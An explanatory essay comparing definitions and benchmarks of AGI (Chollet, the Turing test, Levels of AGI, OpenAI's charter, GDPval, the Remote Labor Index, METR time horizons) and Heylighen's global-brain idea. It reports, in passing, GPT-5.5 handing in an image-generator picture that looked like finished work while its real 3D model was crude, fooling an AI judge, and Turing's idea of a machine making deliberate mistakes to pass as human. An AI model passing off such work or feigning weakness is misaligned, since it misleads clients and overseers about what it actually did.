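Suppose a system can already do everything that people know how to do, but needs 10,000 examples to learn what a person learns from ten. In Chollet's formula, $P$ is 1 for every existing task, so $D$ is zero and the system scores zero. Chollet accepts that a system that can perform a task well from the start "would score poorly". By the same logic, an experienced surgeon gets no credit for surgery. Wang's definition gives a similar result, because the system already has enough knowledge for all of these tasks.

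Slow learning matters more when new things come up often. When a new disease appears, an ordinary doctor would soon be more useful than this system, and might remain so for the next 10,000 patients. The system would be fine for tax returns as long as the law didn't change. Chollet himself says skill is the right measure when one only wants a known task done.

Still, zero is a strange score for a machine that could already do nearly every existing job. Gubrud, who conceived of AGI as a substitute for workers or soldiers, would probably have been satisfied with such a machine, at least until conditions changed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) seems right to object that although efficient learning is clearly a sign of intelligence, it doesn't follow that intelligence is only efficient learning.

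### Learning fast but forgetting every lesson

A system that learns any job in a morning and forgets it overnight could still get full marks on Chollet's measure of intelligence. To keep the formula simple, he assumed that the learner starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, so the measure does not penalize forgetting.

This system could do well in temporary jobs, but it could never become a surgeon, because learning surgery takes years of lessons that build on one another. It therefore can't acquire every skill a human can, and doesn't meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI despite its perfect score on Chollet's measure. Wang's definition also handles this case better, because a system that starts each day in the same state repeats the previous day's mistakes and so has not adapted.

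Current agents partly resemble this learner. Frieder's agents learn a game without changing the underlying model. They keep confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Everything they learn is in those files or in the model's current input, so an agent that lost both would have to learn the game again. A saved script is a skill program in Chollet's sense, so a skill can remain available even when the model that produced it retains nothing it learned.

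Chollet said that the formula could be extended to lifelong learning, and another of his proposals would expose the problem. After a system has learned one game, examiners would give it several unfamiliar variants and measure how much practice each one takes. For example, a system trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends. A learner that remembered the first game would need less practice with the second than one that had forgotten it and had to start from the beginning.

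## Matching people at conversation, tasks and paid work

Chollet and Wang cared about how a system acquires its skills, but many other definitions of AGI are based only on what a system can do. The oldest test of this kind is the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and wanted to replace it with one that could be answered by experiment.

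### The imitation game

The game starts with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and exchanges typed messages with both. The interrogator tries to work out which one is the woman, and the man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Typing hides the machine's voice and appearance, but the interrogator can still raise any subject. Turing's examples were writing a sonnet, adding two large numbers and solving a chess problem.

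Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with four systems and two separate groups of participants. Each interrogator spent five minutes talking to a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person.

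| System | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Interrogators would identify a perfect imitation correctly about 50% of the time, because they would be guessing. They were right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time, so Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late.

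The bottom half of the table is a reason to read the top half cautiously. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o, which can translate, write code and explain tax law. Manner therefore seems to matter more than ability in a five-minute conversation. GPT-4.5's 73% probably means that it was better than real people at meeting strangers' expectations of a person, since it's hard to see how a machine could be more human than a human.

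Even a machine that could do every human job would fail the Turing test if it didn't hide its skill at arithmetic. Turing noticed that this skill would give a computer away, and suggested that it make deliberate mistakes.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Longer conversations and expert interrogators could fix some of these faults, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no such improvement would be enough. Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into the time limit, and a machine stores them all. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the words exchanged so far and sends the next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.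 He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

The usual reply is that nobody could build this machine. If an interrogator types 100 words in five minutes and has only ten sensible choices for each word, the machine would need replies for $10^{100}$ different sequences, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block knew the machine was impractical, but he needed only an imaginary one because his claim was about what "intelligent" means.

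Both sides can be right here. Block's machine is a good reason not to define intelligence as passing a test. As a matter of evidence, an examiner can ignore it, because anything that copes with hours of unpredictable questions must be working out most of its replies. The physical argument doesn't rule out a partial table, however. Small talk between strangers is repetitive, and a modest stock of phrases goes a long way in five minutes, as ELIZA's score suggests. (John Searle's Chinese room, another famous objection to judging by behaviour, depends more on where one draws the boundary of the system.)

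### A job, a cup of coffee and a degree

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's game with an employment test. A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs it can do acceptably. Unlike Turing's game, the test doesn't require the machine to fool anyone, and employers already have some idea of what acceptable work looks like.

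The obvious way to cheat is to write a separate program for every job, but those programs couldn't do a new job that an employer created. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general "habile" systems instead, which could learn a job through teaching and practice, as a new employee does. This ability to learn is part of what Chollet and Wang were asking for.

In Wozniak's coffee test, a machine has to make coffee in a strange house, which means finding the kitchen, recognising the coffee maker, working out how to use it and looking for the mugs. This looks much easier than holding a job, and most adults could do it without considering it an intellectual achievement. The test is a good check on a robot that is supposed to be general, but it is a poor definition of generality. A language model with no body fails automatically, however well it reasons, and a robot that had practised in 10,000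 kitchens might pass but be useless in the garden.

Goertzel's more demanding robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take the same classes as the human students and earn a degree. For a language model, attending for several years is harder than passing the exams, because the student has to remember first-year material in the third year, complete laboratory sessions and work on group projects with other students. A system that forgot each day's lessons by the next day would fail. However, the test takes years to run, and the system would be obsolete by the end.

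### Levels of AGI

These tests all have a single pass mark. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid instead, with performance on one side and generality on the other. The examples are theirs and date from 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | crowdsourced human work |
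| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none |

Morris and colleagues required a general system to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated Deep Blue three levels above the ChatGPT of 2023, but as a narrow system. They thought Competent AGI was closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

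The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. If it were with all adults, even a terrible Finnish translation program would score above the median, because most adults can't translate Finnish at all. To be Competent, a system has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better at some. This standard is more lenient than the later framework by Burnell and colleagues, which counts a single faculty below the human median as a significant weakness, even though Legg worked on both.

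Whether a model can do "most" tasks depends on which tasks are counted, and Morris and colleagues did not list them. They described what a good benchmark would be like and said that new tasks would have to be added to it over time. Without such a list, two people can agree on everything a model can do and still put it on different levels.

### OpenAI's definition, clause by clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's employment test, and closer still to Gubrud's substitute worker. The wording has also mattered commercially, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made some rights depend on AGI. Almost every phrase in the definition can be read in more than one way.

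"Highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition could mean finishing an afternoon's task without help or running a department for a year. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate scale from ability, because people may decide to supervise a system that could work alone. Suppose a machine prescribes drugs better than any doctor, but the law requires a doctor to approve each prescription. It's unclear whether OpenAI's definition would include this machine, because it has the ability but the law prevents it from acting autonomously.

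"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or price. Most buyers will choose a translation that is slightly worse than a professional's but costs a thousandth as much, so a system could take over a line of work without outperforming anyone in quality.

The "humans" a system must match might be average adults, professionals or the best in the world. Average adults are too low a standard, because most of them can't do most skilled jobs. Professionals seem the natural choice, and the benchmarks below use them, but this standard leaves out the work of teams and companies, which includes much of the most valuable work. A system could outperform every individual engineer and still be unable to replace a company that designs airliners, because no one can design an airliner alone.

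"Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs or most of the value. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 are carers and cleaners who each earn $30,000 a year, and 40 are lawyers and programmers who each earn $100,000. A system that can do all the law and programming can do 40% of the jobs but 69% of the work by value, since those jobs account for $4 million of the $5.8 million in wages. It would count as AGI if "most" is measured by value, but not if it is measured by number of jobs. Neither reading counts unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

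The largest ambiguity is whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues leave it out, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, but OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude it. In the example, a system without a body couldn't do most of the jobs, however clever it was.

### Work that loses its price

Value also depends on prices, and automation changes them. Suppose the system takes over the desk work in the invented economy and the price of that work falls by 90%. If people buy the same amount as before, the desk work is now worth $400,000. The carers and cleaners still earn $1.8 million, so the system does 18% of the valuable work instead of 69%. It no longer meets OpenAI's definition, as it did when it was released, even though it is just as capable. If customers bought ten times as much legal advice and software, the value would stay at $4 million and the system would still qualify.

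Something like this has already happened to arithmetic. "Computer" was once a job title for a person who calculated, and a pocket calculator would have scored respectably on a list of valuable jobs from that time. People are no longer paid to do long division, so the calculator would get no credit for it on a list made today.

Freezing the list of jobs and their prices at some date before the automation avoids the problem, and is probably the fairest reading of the charter. But the list goes out of date, because it leaves out new jobs and the content of old ones changes. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is already shifting, and that clients combine skills in new ways and set larger budgets for projects that involve AI.

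Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where the best models will matter most, rather than sample the whole economy, because many tasks aren't worth the price of those models. Their benchmark includes chip design and quantitative trading but leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing the newest models, but it would be a bad test for AGI in OpenAI's sense, because a system could get the top score without being able to do most people's work.

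### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark, is the nearest thing to a test of the charter's definition. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the 1,320 tasks take a person an average of seven hours each and that the occupations involve a substantial amount of digital work. Other experts compare the model's output with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

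In February 2026 the best result was 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good professionals who tied as often would each score 57%, so the model was already beating the expert on most tasks. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score counts all losses equally, whether a report has a clumsy layout or would get the client sued.

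OpenAI seems to have moved on to harder tests. The launch results in its *GPT-6 Astra* include no GDPval score, but they do show 41.4% on AutomationBench, a professional benchmark where the previous model scored 18.1%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 real commissions that freelancers had already completed. The freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. They include product animations, floor plans, musical arrangements and web apps. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

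The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark launched in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All three models now have successors.

Fable 5's 15.8% amounts to 38 acceptable projects out of 240. The testers let it spend up to $150 on each project, a quarter of the $600 that clients had paid on average. But a client would also have to pay for the failures, so if Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within the limit, but someone would still have to identify the 38 acceptable ones.

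Acceptable work is hard to identify. For one commission, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to save money on human evaluators, and the judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the true rate. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order. To detect the fake picture, though, it would have had to open the 3D project and inspect it, and current agents are weak at using that kind of software.

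### METR's measure of task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a length of time instead of a percentage. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of tasks, had AI agents attempt the same ones, and estimated how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The fitted curve has the form

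$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, and $\beta$ is how steeply the chance of success falls as $t$ grows. The agent's time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which that chance is 50%. For example, with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the agent would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results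 on the rest. The human times are those of skilled people new to the project, and somebody who already knew it would usually be quicker.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon as 4 minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes two years later. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

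The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. This would be expected, because multiplying every human time by the same factor changes the horizons but not their growth rate. However, the growth rate could also be wrong if the human testers were better on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

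METR published a new version in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

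### Why the measures disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but only 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks but automated only 4.17% of the Remote Labor Index projects. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could conclude that AI was about to replace office workers or that it was nearly useless.

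The length of the work doesn't seem to be the explanation, because the Center for AI Safety found that success was flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Freelancers spent 29 hours on the average Remote Labor Index project, four times the GDPval average, but a few very long projects pull that figure up. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the median as only 11.5 hours. Long projects also have more parts that can go wrong. If a project had 17 independent parts, and GPT-5.5 had an 85% chance of getting each one right, it would get the whole project right 6.3% of the time, exactly its score. But longer projects would then fail more often, which isn't what the Center found.

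That finding also means that nobody can calculate a meaningful time horizon for freelance work in general. The time a task takes a person is a good guide to its difficulty for agents within software, where most of METR's tasks come from, but a poor one across different kinds of work. Agents can finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

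Differences in task content explain more of the gap. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the results are mainly documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so many of them involve design, video or audio. GPT-5.5 could well be excellent at writing reports and very poor at designing rings. Neither benchmark is a representative sample of paid work, and a combined score would depend on how much weight each was given.

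The harness also matters. Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Some of the rise in scores since launch probably comes from these better conditions. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same time and budget, though, so the harness is less likely to explain the difference between them.

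None of the three benchmarks tests a whole job. The agent gets complete instructions at the start and hands in its work at the end, so it doesn't have to clarify a vague request with the client or adapt to a budget cut partway through. Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

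The research group Epoch AI has tried something closer to Nilsson's test by giving models its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. When the next versions came out, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, so the result may not carry over to other offices. But a model that scores 65% is worth less than 65% of an employee, because someone else has to find what is missing from its work.

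## The global brain and its relation to AGI

An AI model that makes mistakes can still be part of a system that does excellent work, if the person who corrects the mistakes is counted as part of the system. The idea of the global brain extends this to the whole world by treating all people and their information technology as one distributed intelligent system. In this system, people correspond roughly to brain cells and the internet to the connections between them.

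In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes a network that makes decisions, solves problems and discovers ideas, though no person, organisation or machine controls it. Such a network can produce an airliner, which no engineer could design alone. Heylighen calls the global brain a metaphor, but since the 1990s he has tried to turn it into a working model. If he is right, laboratories trying to build general intelligence in one machine may be building only a component of a larger system.

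### Organism, encyclopedia and higher consciousness

Heylighen traces the global brain to three older ideas. One is that a society resembles a living thing. Factories process raw materials somewhat as a stomach digests food, and roads carry the products as arteries carry blood. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer built his sociology on this comparison in the late nineteenth century. He argued that societies and animals both become more complex as they grow, that their parts come to depend on one another, and that both live much longer than their parts. But Spencer did not think societies had brains, because an animal's consciousness sits in a small part of its body, whereas every member of a society is conscious.

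The comparison of society to an organism has often served those in power. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that if the hands rebel against the other organs, the whole body dies. Marxists later objected that the comparison hides conflict, and free-market economists objected that it reduces individuals to cells. Heylighen accepts that it ignores conflict and tends to justify the status quo, but he argues that individuals would have more freedom in a society that was more like an organism.

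In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, the political scientist David Ronfeldt thinks Heylighen's own approach is still too concerned with finding society's organs, and recommends studying forms of organisation instead. That seems right for practical purposes. A government and a market would distribute a scarce vaccine very differently, and deciding which organ each resembles doesn't help anyone choose between them.

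Another source is the dream of a universal encyclopedia. Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of information science, designed a system of linked documents. In 1935 he imagined anyone being able to read any passage on a personal screen from an armchair. At about the same time, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a constantly updated encyclopedia open to everybody, which he thought would lead to world peace. The World Wide Web and Wikipedia have since come close to what both men wanted. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia is approaching a memory for the world but is still far from an active brain. Wells expected too much from shared knowledge, since two countries can agree on every fact about a piece of land and still both want it.

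The most mystical source is the idea of a higher consciousness. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, believed that evolution produces ever more complexity and consciousness. He expected a worldwide network of thought, the noosphere, in which humanity would unite spiritually. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his main works came out only after his death in 1955. Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, updated the idea in 1982 and coined the phrase "global brain". He hoped that meditation would help people around the world work together. Heylighen sees wishful thinking here, because nobody had explained how more communication or awareness would make a global brain appear.

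### Why a large number of people is not enough

The German complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress offered a more scientific-looking argument, and Russell used a similar one. Complex systems tend to reach a new level of organisation once they have enough parts and the parts communicate fast enough. The brain was thought to have about 10 billion neurons, and the world had almost 10 billion people, whom the internet was connecting ever more closely.

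Heylighen replies that the brain is now usually estimated to have 100 billion neurons, so the world's population is nowhere near the supposed threshold. He also regards the argument as a coarse analogy, since it doesn't explain how or why a new level of organisation would emerge. Even an exact match in numbers would prove little, since elephants have more neurons than people and aren't considered more intelligent. An intelligent system needs good organisation as well as capable parts. Goertzel argues in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence* that wiring together an arbitrary collection of pieces of brain would not produce a working cortex.

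People also compete with one another in ways that neurons in a healthy brain don't. Evolution has sometimes turned competitors into a single whole, for example when single cells began to form bodies. But Heylighen stresses that this happens rarely, because free riders can take the benefits of cooperation without doing the work. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that a shared culture can keep free riders in check. Groups whose rules encourage cooperation outcompete other groups, and because people tend to follow the majority, a lone cheat is under strong pressure to conform. But someone who is right when everyone else is wrong comes under the same pressure.

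Knowledge makes cooperation easier because people who share it still have it. For this reason, Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, saw little conflict between contributing to a shared network and looking after oneself. They admitted that inventors and authors often do better by restricting access to their work. They also left open whether a network that combined everyone's knowledge would combine everyone's goals, which can conflict even among people who know the same things.

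### Links that strengthen with use

Heylighen and Bollen based their proposed mechanism on how brains learn. Neurons that are active at the same time tend to form stronger connections. On the Web of 1996, by contrast, a link stayed as its author had made it, regardless of how many people found it useful. Heylighen and Bollen wanted links to become stronger when people followed them and weaker when people didn't.

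To try this out, Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, built a small network out of 150 of the most common English nouns. Each noun had a page that listed ten others, which at first were random. Visitors clicked on the word they associated most strongly with the noun at the top, then did the same on the next page, and made about ten choices on average before they lost interest. Each choice changed the strengths of the links according to these rules:

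- Frequency: the link that the visitor follows gains 1.
- Transitivity: if the visitor goes from A to B to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- Symmetry: if the visitor goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

Suppose a visitor goes from "mind" to "thought" to "idea". The links from "mind" to "thought" and from "thought" to "idea" each gain 1, and the reverse of each gains 0.3. The link from "mind" to "idea" gains 0.5, although the visitor never used it. If enough people take this route, "idea" will enter the list on the "mind" page, and later visitors can go there directly.

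More than 600 people took part in each of two runs, the second of which added the symmetry rule. The top of the list for "mind" changed like this as visitors made choices across the network:

| Rank | At the start | After 600 choices | After 4,200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | table | thought | thought |
| 2 | order | idea | idea |
| 3 | figure | research | knowledge |
| 4 | party | problem | view |
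| 5 | question | need | education |

The network also formed sensible groups of words, although nobody had entered these categories. One group contained "century", "week" and "evening", and another contained "authority", "control", "power" and "influence".

Random early differences could have decided the outcome, because people tend to choose words near the top of a list, which then stay there. This doesn't seem to have happened much, since the two runs started from different random links but ended with groups that overlapped by 76%. Bollen and Heylighen caution that two runs are too few to be sure. In the first run, visitors kept ending up in a cluster of well-connected words, so pages elsewhere had few chances to improve. The symmetry rule reduced this problem by creating links that led back out.

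The experiment shows that a network can organise itself using knowledge that no single visitor supplied. But the visitors already knew that "mind" had more to do with "thought" than with "table", so the network gained something closer to a shared memory than to an ability to solve new problems. It would also have picked up their mistakes, such as a strong link from "bat" to "blind" if most visitors believed that bats were blind.

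### From stored links to solved problems

Heylighen and Bollen's next step was to let the network search for answers, using a process called spreading activation. Each word or document in a query gets some activation, which travels along the links to its neighbours and then to theirs. The activation of item $j$ is

$$A_j = \sum_i w_{ij} A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the activation of an item linked to it and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of that link. The search stops when it finds a good answer or when the activation becomes too weak.

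In their example, a dog keeps licking a mirror and its owner wants to know whether it is ill. A keyword search would miss a useful article about why animals touch glass, because the article contains none of the owner's words. Suppose "dog", "licking" and "mirror" each start with an activation of 1. With invented link strengths, "dog" passes 0.8 to "animal", "licking" passes 0.5 to "touching", and "mirror" passes 0.7 to "glass". The article has a link of strength 0.5 from "animal" and links of strength 0.6 from "touching" and "glass", so its activation is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.12. It ranks above an article on dog grooming whose one link, of strength 0.9 from "dog", gives it an activation of 0.9.

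If no document had the answer, the network would search for a person who did. It might find a vet who had written about similar behaviour, send them the question and store the reply for the next owner. Users would then be parts of the network, because it could draw on their brains as well as their documents. Heylighen and Bollen suggested that people might have to answer some questions in exchange for asking their own.

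Heylighen later extended this idea in *Challenge Propagation*, a theory of how people and machines can deal with problems too complex for any one of them. Suppose a village doctor can't identify a rash and writes to a skin specialist. The specialist recognises an insect bite but not the insect, and passes the question to an entomologist, who identifies it. Next time, the doctor may write straight to the entomologist, much as "mind" acquired a direct link to "idea". According to Athabasca University's *Challenge propagation*, Heylighen's "challenges" include opportunities as well as problems, so noticing a new use for a drug would also count as intelligent.

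In this later model, which Heylighen describes in *The Global Brain*, a link becomes stronger when the people or machines it connects benefit from what travels along it. This rule is better than counting clicks, since people often click on things that turn out to be useless, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to find out whether what traveled along the link helped.

Heylighen expects the network to gain practical versions of omniscience, omnipotence and omnibenevolence within a few decades. The mechanism gives some reason to expect more knowledge and power, but less reason to expect benevolence, because a network that became better at solving everyone's problems would also become better at helping people commit crimes such as burglary.

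A language model can now answer the question about the dog without a self-organising Web. It learned the necessary associations from text that millions of people wrote, so it depends on their collective knowledge, but one company trained it and can run it on its own computers. A single AI system can therefore do part of what Heylighen and Bollen wanted from the network.

### How AGI and the global brain differ

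The two ideas answer the question of what counts as one system in opposite ways, and most of the other differences follow from that.

| | AGI | Global brain |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | an AI system | all people and their information technology |
| Origin | a developer designs and trains it | it grows out of many separate uses of the network |
| Control | its developer or user, if they can keep control | nobody, in Heylighen's version |
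| Part people play | builders, users and the comparator | components |
| Success | performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks | solves personal and global problems better than people could before |

Some systems, such as patchwork AGI, fall between the global brain and a single AGI. In patchwork AGI, a network of AI agents has general intelligence that none of the agents has alone, and the network need not include people.

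The global brain automatically passes any test of breadth because it includes everyone, so it can do whatever any person can do, such as make coffee, write a sonnet or fly an airliner. But this shows as little about the network itself as counting IBM's engineers as part of Deep Blue would show about the computer. A claim that the global brain is generally intelligent needs evidence that the network can bring the right abilities together when a problem calls for them.

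It is hard to judge how well the network does this, because no people are left outside it to compare it with. Researchers could compare the network with its own past, for example by measuring how quickly the world identified new diseases in 1980 and today. But laboratories also have better equipment now, so faster results wouldn't all be due to better connections between people.

### Separate routes beyond human intelligence

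Goertzel was interested in both ideas, and he and Heylighen founded a discussion group for global brain researchers. In an abstract that appears in IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), Goertzel says that building AGI and the emergence of a global brain look at first like separate routes to intelligence beyond the human level. A laboratory could build AGI while the rest of the network remained no better organised. Better ways of finding experts and sharing results could also improve the network a great deal without any machine reaching AGI.

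Heylighen has gone further and argued that superhuman intelligence will have to come from a network of people, computers and other technology. His *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the possibility that an AI system could become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. Heylighen objects that intelligence cannot develop in a closed system because it depends on constant, detailed interaction with the outside world. P2P Foundation Wiki's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* quotes his prediction about the network from another of his papers.

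This is a reasonable argument against an isolated computer, but AI companies are building agents that use the web, run programs and get feedback from millions of users, and robots can give them senses and hands. The argument shows at most that a superintelligence would need plenty of contact with the world, which a single AI system could have. Heylighen could reply that such a system would then belong to the global brain. That is true, but pocket calculators also belong to it in this sense, and membership doesn't determine how much of the thinking happens inside a single part.

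According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research argues that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years, and that separating AI from people makes the technology dangerous and unproductive. Humanity as a whole can certainly do things that no person or company can, but this doesn't show whether a machine could outperform human organisations, which is what people who worry about superintelligence, or hope for it, want to know.

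### AGI as the network's conscious theater

Goertzel thinks AGI and the global brain would help each other. In the 1990s he distinguished between intelligent programs that run on the Web and a Web that is itself intelligent. He thought the Web had a practical advantage because no single computer of the time was powerful enough to match a brain, but all of them together were. That advantage has shrunk now that companies own enormous data centres, but his proposal for organising the network doesn't depend on it.

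Goertzel, in *Mindplexes*, describes three phases:

- Computers help people communicate and work together, as they did when he wrote in 2003.
- The internet becomes a mind, or a set of minds.
- Intelligence of every kind changes so much that people today could not understand the result.

AGI would take the network from the first phase to the second, making it a "mindplex", a group of minds that also has a powerful mind of its own. In a healthy person, the whole mind dominates its parts, while in a club or a company, the members do nearly all the thinking. In a mindplex, the members and the whole would both think for themselves, and neither would dominate.

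The AGI would serve as the network's "central conscious theater". The phrase comes from global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In Veitas and Weinbaum's summary (*Cognitive Development of the Web*, 2014), many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for attention, and the winner's information goes out to all the others, which briefly devote most of their resources to it. For example, a guest at a noisy party who hears their own name will stop thinking about the food and listen.

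The internet has plenty of specialists but no good equivalent of this. Suppose hospitals in five countries each record a few cases of an unusual pneumonia. An AGI that read all their reports could notice the pattern and alert laboratories, airlines and health ministries at the same time. Goertzel thinks such an AGI would make the global brain's thinking more unified and its goals more explicit. The AGI could in turn learn from the people, software and information on the internet. He suggests that it might eventually become a "global AI nanny" that helps society watch over its own safety, though he acknowledges the dangers.

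Baars's theory, which Goertzel borrows, doesn't obviously call for an AGI. In the theory, competition determines which information is broadcast, so no intelligent director is needed. Newspapers and emergency alerts already broadcast important information to many specialists at once. Goertzel could answer that picking out the five relevant hospital reports from millions takes broad understanding. That is a good reason to think an AGI would do the job better, but it doesn't show that a global brain would be impossible without one.

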